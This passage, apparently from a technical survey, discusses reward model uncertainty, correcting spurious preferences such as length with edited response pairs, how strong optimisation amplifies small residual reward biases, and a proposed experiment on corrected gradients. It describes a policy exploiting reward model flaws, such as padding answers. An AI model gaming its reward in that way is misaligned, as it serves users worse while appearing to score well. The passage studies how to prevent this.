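To find out how uncertain real reward models are, they trained ten in the same way on the same data. On everyday chat prompts, the ten disagreed noticeably about how much better the preferred response was, with a median variance of 1.4 on a 20-point scale. On reasoning prompts, the variance was only 0.01. This disagreement can reveal random error but not a mistake that all ten models learned from the data.

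### Correcting preferences with edited responses

A pair of responses that differ in one respect can correct a text reward model in roughly the way a gradient target corrects an image evaluator. Suppose correct answers in the training data also tend to be long, so the model rewards length. An editor pads a good answer with empty sentences and marks the two versions as equally good. Training the model to give them equal scores removes the benefit of that padding, much as a mask removes sensitivity to a feature. If the editor instead adds a factual error and marks that version as worse, the pair also supplies the sign of the change in score, which should be negative.

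Tilting the policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the difference in their scores. If the corrected model still gives a padded answer an extra 0.1, its odds rise by only 11% at λ = 1, but by a factor of 7.4 at λ = 0.05. At the smaller λ, ten such additions multiply the odds by nearly 500 million. Edited pairs usually cover a single change to an ordinary response, but a strongly optimised policy can reach responses many changes away. The correction therefore has to hold for combinations of edits missing from the training data, which is the discrete version of moving beyond the radius.

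Written reasons, or rationales, can also supply the missing information. People can mark the sentence that makes an answer wrong, or explain why they preferred one response, and a reward model can learn to predict these reasons along with its score. This resembles matching a saliency map to human attention and has a similar weakness, because a model can produce the right reason while its score depends on something else. Editing the answer can test for this. If the model gives a false date as the reason for a low score, correcting the date should raise the score, and changing the layout should not.

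A direct test of corrected gradients in preference models would need two reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons, only one of which had direction training. The same optimiser would train a generator against each, well past the point where ordinary training starts to harm the results, and people would judge the outputs at several distances from the starting generator. A third reward model trained on random gradient targets would show whether any benefit came from the directions or from regularisation, as the random maps did for HINT. The experiments on ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and the worst-case shift can't show whether corrected gradients help in this way, because each kept its reward model fixed while the generator trained. Kim and Sim considered adversarially training the reward model but judged it impractical, since it would need a more expressive model and far more labelled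 data.
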